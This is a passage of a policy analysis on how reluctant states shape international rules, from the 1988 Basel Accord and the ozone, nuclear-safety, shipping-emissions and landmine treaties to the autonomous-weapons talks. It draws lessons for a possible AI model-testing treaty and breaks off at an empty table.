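A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. When borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital is less likely to fail. Capital is also expensive. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If both banks' shareholders expect a 50 per cent return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less.

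A regulator that requires its country's banks to hold more capital makes them safer but helps foreign banks take their business. A government that required sixty days of outside testing for AI models would face the same problem if other governments required none.

In January 1986 American regulators proposed a rule that would tie each bank's capital to the riskiness of its assets. American banks protested that it would put them at a disadvantage. The regulators came to believe they could get the rule through at home only if foreign banks faced a similar one, according to *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005), a study of Japan's part in the accord.

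Regulators from the main banking countries already met in the Basle Committee (now usually spelled Basel), so it was the obvious place to negotiate. The committee worked by consensus. The introduction to the updated accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1998), describes it as a statement agreed by all the members. But the committee's earlier work on capital had made little progress, and in autumn 1986 the Americans began separate talks with the Bank of England.

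### A rule for New York and London

The Bank of England had its own reasons to take part. Japanese banks with little capital were putting pressure on the City of London, and the Bank disliked a standard emerging in the European Community.

The Americans and the British disagreed about what counted as capital. Only the Americans accepted certain convertible bonds, and only the British accepted some perpetual preferred shares. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) settled the matter by putting the disputed items in a separate class that could count only up to half the value of the undisputed capital, after a deduction for intangible assets.

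The proposal also gave each type of asset a weight. An ordinary loan to a company counted in full, a short-term loan to another bank counted at a quarter of its value, and cash did not count. A bank that lent mostly to companies would therefore need more capital than one of the same size that lent mostly to other banks.

The two authorities, a leader coalition that had made a rule without Japan, the least willing party, published the proposal in January 1987 and wrote that they hoped other countries would follow it. Before then, if the committee had failed to agree, each country would have kept regulating alone and Japanese banks would have kept their cost advantage. After the proposal, failure would leave Japan outside a rule that covered its banks' two most important foreign markets.

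Japanese banks took this as a threat. Tamura, who interviewed Japanese regulators and bankers, reports that the banks feared exclusion from New York and London, which would have been a disaster for their international business. They complained that the proposal's real purpose was to slow their growth, but did not think they could reject it.

### What Japan asked for and what it got

Japanese banks owned large amounts of shares in other companies, and many of these shares were worth far more than the banks had paid. The banks argued that these unrealised gains, meaning the rise in value of shares they had not yet sold, had long served as a cushion against bad loans. The Anglo-American proposal left these gains out of its main measure of capital, although supervisors could take some account of them afterwards. Japan wanted 70 per cent of them to count.

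At its April 1987 meeting, the committee decided to work towards a standard based on the Anglo-American proposal. Japan objected but was isolated. The American and British delegates replied that share prices were too volatile to rely on, and the Germans opposed any wider definition of capital. Japan's Ministry of Finance refused to commit fully unless the definition took unrealised gains into account.

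When an American delegation visited Japan in June, the ministry showed it what the proposed formula implied for each country's banks. Japanese banks came out with extremely low capital, British banks with extremely high capital, and American banks in between. Yet the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to nine Japanese banks, while it had downgraded many large American banks because of bad loans to oil companies, farmers and developing countries. The ministry argued that a safety rule shouldn't contradict the market's view of which banks were safe. The ratings may instead have reflected the Japanese government's policy of not letting any bank fail. By the end of the visit, the Americans had indicated that part of the gains could count, and the Japanese had agreed to join the effort.

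The remaining dispute was mostly over how much of their unrealized gains on shares banks could count as capital. Japanese share prices were rising quickly, and in August the banks' association said it no longer insisted on 70 per cent. In September the three countries settled on 45 per cent, which reflected the Japanese tax of 50 to 60 per cent on gains when a bank sold the shares. The gains would go into a second class of capital, which could make up no more than half of the total.

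Japan got some other terms it wanted. The rule treated some secured loans as less risky than unsecured ones, which suited Japanese banks because they always asked companies for collateral. Each national regulator could also decide whether a bank had to deduct its shares in other banks from its own capital. Japanese banks held many such shares, and Japan's regulators later required the deduction only where banks had bought the shares to inflate their capital.

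The final rule of July 1988 set minimum capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. The committee's chairman later said its members had set the number "by the seat of the pants". The Japanese delegation had expected something between 7 and 9 per cent and did not object.

### The reluctant party's government

Japan's banks were more reluctant than its Ministry of Finance. The ministry worried that the banks were lending abroad on thin profit margins with little experience of managing risk. It had issued guidance in 1986 to make them hold more capital, but they had not complied. The ministry could use an international rule to achieve this, much as West Germany's chancellor had used foreign demands at the 1978 Bonn summit.

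The banks had no seat at the negotiations and depended on the ministry for news of them. Tamura writes that officials leaked information selectively and warned bankers that the terms might be very severe. The banks began to raise large amounts of new capital in April 1987, eight months before the committee published a draft, and raised about 10 trillion yen over three years. This timing suggests that the prospect of the rule changed their behaviour. But they also kept lending more, so their ratio of capital to assets hardly improved until 1989.

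The ministry also tried issue linkage within Japan. It offered banks easier ways to meet the rule, such as packaging their housing loans and selling them to investors. The offer achieved little because one group of banks objected that the packaged loans would compete with bonds that only they could issue. This suggests that an inducement may do very little if it divides the people it is meant to win over. A second attempt, in 1992, worked better. The ministry tied a law on minimum capital to permission for banks to enter the securities business, which they had wanted for decades, and the banks did not openly oppose the law.

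### Was it leadership or redistribution?

Kapstein attributes the accord to market pressures, shared knowledge about the risks and leadership from powerful states. On this account, everyone stood to gain from a safer banking system, but competition stopped each country from acting alone.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject the idea of joint gains. They argue that American policymakers proposed the rule to solve a political problem at home and to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. In their view, Japan agreed only because the United States used its power over financial markets to remove the option of leaving things as they were.

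The evidence supports part of each account. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), which announced the deal with the Americans, gave both safety and competition as grounds for a common rule. The committee had spent years developing ways to compare capital across countries, including a division into classes, and negotiators reused that idea when they needed a compromise. This fits Kapstein's emphasis on shared knowledge. Oatley and Nabors's claim about power fits the timing, since years of discussion in the committee had achieved little, but Japan accepted the principle of a common rule within six months of the Anglo-American proposal in 1987.

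The claim about redistribution is weaker. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), an analysis of bank share prices, found that the accord raised the wealth of Japanese banks' shareholders by 31.63 per cent and had no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere. Quillin, in a chapter on how Japan carried out the accord, also concludes that investors at the time saw it as a victory for Japanese banks. Tamura adds that Japanese regulators and banks both in 1988 considered the negotiations a success.

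These findings count against the view that the accord took money from Japanese banks, but they don't show what the Americans intended. The United States may have set out to weaken Japanese banks but made too many concessions to succeed. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected, and Japanese investors in the late 1980s were very optimistic. One leading securities firm predicted that the Nikkei share index, then almost 39,000, would reach 80,000 by the mid-1990s.

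Japan probably agreed to a common rule because its banks' market access was under threat. The rule was easier for Japan than the first proposal because Japanese banks did more than a third of the world's international lending, so New York and London would have lost business by shutting them out. The Americans and British never had to show whether they would have carried out the threat.

Rivalry had made the United States more eager for a common rule. In the earlier model, a party that resents its rival's gains will accept a stricter rule if the rule hurts the rival. American banks wanted Japanese banks under the same rule for a similar reason. Japan could accept it because its banks expected the 45 per cent concession to protect their position. Each side expected to do well against the other. They could not both have been right, but the deal may have depended on their disagreement about the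 future.

### How much safety the concession cost

The concession made the rule weaker than a plain 8 per cent requirement. For example, a Japanese bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 billion yen needs 80 billion of capital, at least 40 billion of which must be shareholders' money and retained profits. If the bank also owns shares that cost 11 billion and are now worth 100 billion, it can count 45 per cent of the 89 billion unrealised gain, or about 40 billion, as the rest of its capital. At the 70 per cent that Japan first asked for, a gain of 57 billion would have been enough.

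If share prices then halve, the gain falls to 39 billion, of which about 18 billion counts. The bank's ratio drops from 8 per cent to 5.8 per cent, although none of its borrowers has defaulted. Share prices are also likely to fall when many borrowers are in trouble, which is when a bank most needs its capital.

According to Euromoney's *Japan*, an article on the later rescue of Japanese banks, American and British regulators had wanted to raise those banks' equity capital from 4 per cent of assets to 8 per cent, but a concession let the banks make up the second 4 per cent from gains on shares. The article called the concession a capitulation that had defeated the accord's purpose. The Nikkei peaked at just under 40,000 at the end of 1989 and spent much of the early 1990s at around 19,000. Salomon Brothers estimated in 1991 that the average capital ratio of Japan's large city banks would be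 about 8.1 per cent with the index at 22,500 but only 7.4 per cent at 18,500.

That claim is slightly overstated, because other countries' banks could also fill the second class of capital, using different items, and the rule still imposed a minimum that Japan had been unable to enforce alone. When Japanese bankers wanted a lower standard in 1992, their regulators refused, arguing that leniency would damage confidence in the country's banks.

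But the regulators made less visible concessions. They let banks keep bad loans on their books in the hope that the economy would recover. When some large banks began to miss the standard, they changed the accounting rules for shareholdings, which made the banks' ratios look better without improving their capital. Tamura regards this as abandoning strict implementation in practice. Meanwhile, more than 100 countries had formally adopted the accord by the late 1990s, although Quillin points out that it had no enforcement mechanism and that nobody had made a systematic effort to spread it.

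An AI testing standard could fail in the same way. The reluctant state might accept a demanding number, such as sixty days, after winning a definition of "new model" that excluded most of its developers' releases. Anyone comparing only the headline numbers would then think the treaty was stricter than it was.

### Leaving the old trade agreement

The largest traders used market access more bluntly at the end of the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that produced the WTO in the 1990s. They left the old GATT agreement and joined the new one, so any country that refused the new rules would lose its old rights in their markets. Every member still consented, so the result formally obeyed Underdal's law, but the large traders had made refusal worse for reluctant countries than it was before.

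Breaking a deadlock this way can work even if the new rules do not benefit everyone. A country may sign because it would rather have the new agreement than no agreement with its largest customers, even if it preferred the old agreement to either. Oatley and Nabors describe the Basel Accord in similar terms. The tactic can therefore produce a strict rule, a bad rule or one that mainly serves the countries with the biggest markets.

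### Ozone

Governments used both penalties and payments to protect the ozone layer, and the rules tightened quickly. The convention they agreed on in Vienna in 1985 did not control ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a partial cut. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main chemicals and created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the change. If the Vienna convention showed what the least willing parties would accept in 1985, they accepted much more five years later.

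The protocol restricted trade between its members and countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join would lose part of its market and some of its supplies. Models of clubs support this kind of penalty on outsiders, and Barrett thought it credible. The fund was for developing countries that might gain too little from ozone protection to justify the cost of new equipment. A trade penalty alone could have forced them to join at a loss.

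The protocol also lets members tighten controls on the chemicals it already covers by majority vote, through a procedure called adjustment. Adding new chemicals still requires an amendment that countries must ratify, so countries that joined gave up only part of their veto in advance. The models of lock-in suggest that this should have deterred reluctant countries. It may have mattered less here because the cost of giving up the chemicals was falling.

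That cost was falling because of substitutes, and sceptics argue that these, rather than the treaty's design, explain its success. Once chemical firms could see replacements coming, they had less to lose from controls and something new to sell. Strict international limits would even help them by stopping competitors from undercutting the replacements with the old product. Governments that had been protecting those firms could then accept a phase-out on its merits, so Underdal's law would predict a strict treaty even without clever design.

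This is a good explanation for the countries where the firms were based. It works less well for developing countries, which had to buy the replacements and had few firms that would profit from them. The fund and the trade limits are more plausible reasons for those countries to join. The objection also leaves out the effect of the negotiations on the substitutes, since firms have more reason to develop a replacement if they expect governments to restrict the original.

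Substitutes probably determined how strict a rule the producing countries would accept, and the treaty's terms probably brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. It is less clear whether the same terms would have worked without substitutes. Victor reports striking progress under the protocol against gases that warm the climate, so the treaty has been useful beyond its original purpose, but this progress doesn't show whether its terms would have worked without substitutes.

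### Power stations and an isolated Britain

Britain held a veto over the European directive on large combustion plants, which limited pollution from power stations and factories, but it made concessions once other governments had compensated its allies. Hovi and Sprinz stress that the result depended on whether an isolated Britain was willing to keep insisting on its demands. In a body that meets constantly, a government that blocks a measure everyone else supports will soon need their help with something else. That is a plausible reason for Britain's retreat, but the evidence for it is weaker than in Japan's case, because Britain's own view of the pollution may have changed over the same years, which would also explain the concessions.

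The case shows that a government can use a veto more easily when others also object. If three of five governments oppose a strict testing rule, each can present its position as reasonable. Compensating two of them might lead the third to give way without being offered anything, and could cost much less than buying the consent of the most reluctant government.

### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, the more willing governments made refusal less attractive instead of relying only on persuasion or rewards. Japan risked losing access to financial markets in London and New York, reluctant trading countries risked losing their existing trade rights, and countries outside the ozone treaty faced trade restrictions. The pressure on Britain was less definite: it faced the discomfort of being the only country blocking its partners.

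The governments that applied this pressure controlled something the others needed and could not easily find elsewhere. Two countries were enough to change Japan's position because they had the two leading financial centres. A larger group of countries with small banking markets could have adopted the same rule without worrying Japanese banks. For AI, the most obvious equivalent is access to advanced chips, though a threat to withhold them would lose its force if the reluctant state could make its own.

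Pressure on reluctant states usually came with a concession. The money paid through the Multilateral Fund did not loosen the controls on ozone-destroying chemicals, but Japan's concession changed the rule's definition of capital and so weakened the protection the rule was meant to provide. Governments seeking a strict AI standard would do better to offer a reluctant state something outside the standard, such as money, than an exemption from it.

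In the Basel and ozone cases, some on the reluctant side came to want the rule themselves. The Japanese ministry wanted safer banks, and the chemical firms wanted to sell replacements. Outside pressure gave these supporters an argument to use against opponents at home. Without them, the pressure might have produced only resentment.

These examples are all successes, however, and governments have also threatened, paid and isolated reluctant states without getting a stricter rule. In the successful cases, each reluctant party was dealing with allies or major trading partners, and none was asked to limit something it regarded as essential to its military security.

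## Treaties held down or blocked by reluctant states

Governments that wanted stricter rules have also failed to get them. In 2015 Switzerland and its European supporters could not make tougher design rules for nuclear power stations binding. Since 2025 the United States and its partners have held up a charge on ships' emissions that most voting countries had approved. Other governments obtained strict bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but only by going ahead without the largest military powers.

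### Nuclear power stations

The Convention on Nuclear Safety dates from 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It requires governments to keep their regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, to assess plants' safety and to prepare for emergencies. It contains no detailed technical standards and no penalties. Its preamble, reproduced in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety* (1999), leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant.

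Instead of enforcement, the convention relies on peer review. About every three years, each member reports on its own plants, the other members send questions, and delegates discuss the answers in Vienna. The debates are confidential, so a country that does badly is embarrassed mainly in front of other regulators. These modest terms attracted wide membership. The convention had 77 parties by 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which administers the treaty.)

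Japan's reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety had been through four rounds of review before a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. Its nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have obliged countries to design and build nuclear plants with the aim of preventing accidents and limiting their effects. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) sets out the amendment's history. A further sentence, quoted in PreventionWeb's *US, Europeans row over post Fukushima nuclear safety step*, applied the same objectives to existing plants. That was probably the expensive part, since modifying an old reactor usually costs more than changing the design of one that hasn't been built.

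The United States and Russia both resisted. A Bloomberg report carried by Swissinfo noted that they were cooperating on this even though their relations were at a post-Cold War low over Ukraine. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors. States that are otherwise rivals can evidently share an interest in a weak safety rule.

Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, reported that opponents argued the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments. The objection had some basis, since an amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and even then would bind only those that had ratified it.

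Neither the United States nor Russia had a formal veto over the text. According to the IAEA, a two-thirds majority of those voting had called the 2015 conference, and if consensus failed, two-thirds of all the parties could have adopted the amendment. But Switzerland did not force a vote. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, explained that the opponents could have refused to ratify. The two countries had about 30 per cent of the world's reactors between them, so they were pivotal in Underdal's later sense. The amendment might have entered into force without them, but it would not have covered many of the plants it was meant to make safer.

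On 9 February 2015 the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration. According to the IAEA, the conference's president had offered it as an alternative when it became clear that the Swiss proposal could not win consensus. The declaration keeps much of the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it asks for regular safety assessments and reasonably practicable improvements, which leaves each country to judge what is practicable.

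Swiss officials seem to have been unsure what to call this result. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, the head of ENSI, says the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" without the support of the major nuclear countries. In ENSI's own account, he says the goal could not have been achieved without those countries' consent. The account adds that governments could apply the declaration without delay.

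Adopting a declaration instead of the Swiss amendment weakened the outcome less than their difference in legal status suggests. The convention would have had no penalty for breaking the amendment either, and members would have checked compliance through the same peer review. As the German Environment Ministry points out, members now have to report on how they apply the declaration's principles. The amendment would, however, have given national regulators and courts a firmer legal basis for demanding changes to old plants.

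It is hard to establish whether peer review has made plants safer. After Fukushima many countries added backup generators, pumps and flood defences, but their regulators ordered much of this work before the declaration existed. The European Union put a similar safety objective into binding law in July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference. The reviews may have spread good ideas and helped regulators argue for funding at home. But they did not correct the weaknesses in Japan's system before 2011, and the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's study responded to reviews mostly by promising more. Peer review probably helps governments that already want to improve, but there is little evidence that it influences the others.

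After reluctant countries blocked a common rule, European governments could still adopt a stricter one by themselves, because a safer reactor mainly protects the people who live near it. France benefits from better French reactors even if American ones stay as they are.

### A charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 members, regulates shipping, which produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The agency's Net-Zero Framework would require ships to use progressively cleaner fuel and charge those that exceeded set limits. The money would be used to reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

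The IMO's environment committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* breaks down the vote by country. The supporters included China, India, Japan and the members of the European Union. The United States had left the talks. Formal adoption was due at a special session in October.

The IMO's rules seemed well suited to overcoming a few reluctant states. Føhrby, who works on government affairs at a centre for zero-carbon shipping, explains that adoption needs a two-thirds majority. An amendment can then take effect by tacit acceptance. Governments don't have to act for it to enter into force, and it fails only if a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, formally object. This reverses the ratification problem that the Swiss had faced. According to LISCR,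 which runs Liberia's ship registry, negotiators were also considering explicit acceptance, under which two-thirds of the parties, with half of the tonnage, would have to notify the IMO that they agreed before an amendment could take effect.

In August the United States began a campaign against the framework. Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, announced on behalf of four government departments that the country would not accept the framework. In a later statement, officials listed visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions as possible penalties for countries that supported it.

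*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, reports that nine diplomats said Americans had also made threats in private. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors would be barred from going ashore in American ports if he voted for the plan, and Caribbean diplomats were told that they might be unable to enter the United States. The nine diplomats said the harshest language went to small or poor countries that depended on the American economy. The White House and the State Department denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

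On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, and Lloyd's List counted 21 abstentions and eight absences. China, which had supported the framework in April, voted for delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had also supported it but abstained, according to Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025). CIMAC, an association of engine makers, reported that India also voted for delay.

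| Meeting and question | For going ahead | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: approve the framework | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| October 2025: continue without adjourning | 49 | 57 | 21 |
| Spring 2026: keep the framework as the basis for talks (no formal vote) | 59 | 51 | – |

Adjournment needed only 54 of the 106 votes cast, whereas adoption would have needed 71, so the opponents had an easier task than the supporters. Even so, the motion to adjourn would have failed if four of the countries that voted for it had voted against it.

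Researchers at University College London (UCL), in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, took the changed votes as evidence that the threats had worked. The shipowners' association BIMCO (2025) gave a reason for caution, saying that support had been weak all along, since many countries that once held strong views had abstained in April. Some of the countries that changed sides probably had their own reasons, and the American threats seem especially unlikely to explain China's vote. But the margin was small and many first-hand accounts describe pressure on small countries, so the threats probably changed the result.

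Majority voting didn't prevent this, but it shaped the United States' tactics. A reluctant state without a veto needs allies, and since each IMO member has one vote, the easiest allies to recruit are countries that depend on that state for something else. The United States used issue linkage to oppose an agreement, whereas willing governments had used it to bring Japan into the Basel Accord.

In the three-party example, majority voting with free amendments produced a testing rule of 50, B's ideal. Suppose C can make B lose 35 for supporting any rule above 20. B would lose only 30 by accepting 20, so it sides with C, and the rule becomes 20, C's ideal. Under unanimity, C's veto guaranteed only that the rule would be no stricter than 40.

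Talks resumed in 2026. In March the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports figures from the UCL researchers, who favour the framework, showing that 59 countries at the spring meeting backed the agreed text as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. By their count, five countries had switched back to supporting the framework and ten had moved from abstaining to supporting it, while only two had gone the other way. Seven countries backed a rival proposal from Japan, and 24 backed one led by Argentina.

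The supporters had recovered their majority but were well short of two-thirds, or 74 of those 110 countries. The delegates chose not to vote. The State Department claimed that its coalition had opened the way to alternatives without a carbon price (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Liberia and Panama, which run two of the largest ship registries, backed the American efforts. Their tonnage could matter more than their two votes if the argument over acceptance returned.

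A working group made some progress in September. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported broad support for a Chinese proposal on reward payments, and observers thought two-thirds of states now favoured a central system of charges and rewards. But the group that met in late November produced no agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) adds that some states objected even to formally recognising a summary of the informal talks. Several delegations argued that the treaty they were amending did not allow mandatory payments. When the environment committee met on 30 November, it took over the day reserved for the adoption vote, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported.

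*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that by 3 December governments were about to postpone adoption again and reopen the fuel targets they had approved in 2025. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, if the committee approved its report the next day and the later talks succeeded. One compromise under discussion would require smaller cuts until 2040 and larger ones afterwards. *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, who said that substantive changes must circulate for six months before adoption. He wanted to avoid another divisive vote. The IMO can decide by majority, but its members were seeking consensus in this case, as members did in many of the environmental regimes that Breitmeier and colleagues studied.

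Countries that prefer the default outcome can get it by delaying the framework, without having to defeat it. However, the default may become less attractive to them. The European Union already charges ships for emissions on voyages to its ports, and other governments may introduce their own rules. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework, partly because the industry fears a patchwork of regional rules. If regional rules multiply, some reluctant governments might begin to prefer a global charge.

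### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments that wanted to ban landmines first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus (and have more recently discussed autonomous weapons). In May 1996 they agreed on new restrictions, including a requirement that metal detectors be able to find the mines, but landmines remained legal. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997.

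Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines wrote the Mine Ban Treaty at Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed them to vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before it had to comply. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their minefields, though they can request more time for clearance. The treaty allows no reservations, so a country cannot join while exempting itself from a clause it dislikes.

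Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. It began separate talks in 2007 after the consensus forum again failed to agree on a ban, and more than 100 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Britain, which had used these weapons in Iraq five years earlier, gave them up. The negotiators made one important concession to American allies by letting their forces continue to take part in operations alongside countries that keep cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

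In 2011 the United States supported a weaker agreement, negotiated in the consensus forum, that would have banned only older cluster munitions. It failed because about 50 governments objected, most of them supporters of the Dublin treaty. They feared that a second treaty would make the newer weapons acceptable again. The consensus requirement protected the stricter rule in this case, but the governments that had rejected the Dublin treaty still had no specific limit on their cluster munitions. It is debatable whether civilians were better off.

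The treaties seem to have influenced some countries that did not join them. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The United States has hardly used such mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 it promised not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, after years of criticism.

But the United States had banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, well before the treaty, so the treaty cannot explain all of this restraint. The restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled the 2014 promise in 2020, and President Biden restored most of it in 2022. The United States then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both weapons extensively there. Public disapproval seems to have discouraged governments from using these weapons when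 they had little need of them, but much less so when they thought a war depended on them.

In 2025 five members of the landmine treaty (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never accepted the ban. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty that March. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, which does not let a member complete its withdrawal during a war. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the landmine treaty.

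Barrett's condition for a self-enforcing treaty is that no member would do better by leaving. The treaty met this condition for these countries while they thought an invasion unlikely. When they changed their minds, restraint seemed riskier, and the treaty had no means of penalizing departure. Leaving was also quick, since a country at peace can be out six months after it announces its withdrawal.

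The landmine treaty was still worth having. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of land. Many of the victims were in poor countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, and people there were safer when their governments and neighbouring states gave up mines, whatever the United States did. A strict treaty makes sense without the main users if its members' restraint prevents much of the harm and doesn't leave them exposed to outsiders. A treaty on dangerous AI models may not meet either condition, because states without frontier developers would restrain few of the people who build such models, and a model released elsewhere could still harm their citizens.

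### Why pressure did not raise these standards

The willing countries had the valuable markets in the banking talks, but in the shipping talks the United States was reluctant and had a valuable market of its own. The European Union also has important ports, but the small countries whose votes were in doubt had reason to fear that the United States would carry out its threats first. In the nuclear safety talks, Switzerland and its supporters had little to offer or withhold that would have persuaded the United States to rebuild old plants.

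Complying with the rule was also expensive. In Singapore in October 2026, sustainable methanol cost more than twice as much per unit of energy as ordinary marine fuel. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, could expect substitutes to become affordable. Oil exporters stood to lose from cleaner shipping even if the new fuels became cheap.

Reluctant governments also had less internal reason to change. Unlike Japan's finance ministry, the American officials who might have used foreign pressure to push for change at home were leading the campaign against the shipping measure. Wright said they had taken the measure's expected approval as a challenge.

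## What states have agreed on AI so far

The longest-running international talks about AI concern autonomous weapons. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Supporters of a landmine ban gave up on the same forum in the 1990s. In November 2026 its 128 members had to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Most wanted to, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the members agreed only to spend two more years on a text whose legal force is undecided.

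Underdal's law predicts roughly this result. But agreements can also be thin because talks are at an early stage or because governments sincerely disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Governments have held other AI negotiations under different decision rules, and comparing them helps to separate these explanations.

### How the weapons text shrank

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. Anews notes that some of these weapons don't use AI, and that a drone isn't autonomous in this sense if its operator makes the targeting decisions. AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

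In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument". The mandate required the group to work by consensus and "without prejudging" what kind of instrument it would be, according to a United Nations meeting transcript (2026). The experts could therefore draft rules for three years without settling whether they would be binding. This may have made drafting easier, since governments have less reason to fight over wording that may never bind them.

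By December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025). It came with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a clause for years and still reject it at the end of the negotiations.

The final session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changing provisions that had wide support. The final report dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covered only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, whereas the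 draft had covered all international law, including human rights law.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, says the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Their delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

The experts kept a definition of the weapons, a statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. In another transcript from the United Nations, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and judgement created no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant human control over a weapon.

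WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned before the session against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs. Like any text agreed clause by clause, the remaining text may be weaker than what either Russia or the United States alone would have required.

The members still agreed on more than they had before. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) stressed that all 128 had now agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. At the previous review conference, in 2021, they had only reaffirmed some general principles from 2019.

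### What each side wanted in November

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) described as a highlight of that month's meeting. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate. Halfway through the November conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some of these states may not have had a vote, since six of the 76 supporters that Human Rights Watch reported in September were not members of the convention.

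Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons and wanted governments to agree on it within a year. Campaigners had also asked for a one-year mandate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

Russia led the opposition. It argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Its delegates also delayed the start of the conference by demanding limits on participation by the European Union and non-governmental organisations. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The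 United States was still unwilling to commit to a binding treaty, and had proposed taking five years. Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch adviser, replied that governments can agree on treaties in 15 months.

| Issue | Supporters of a treaty | Reluctant states | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
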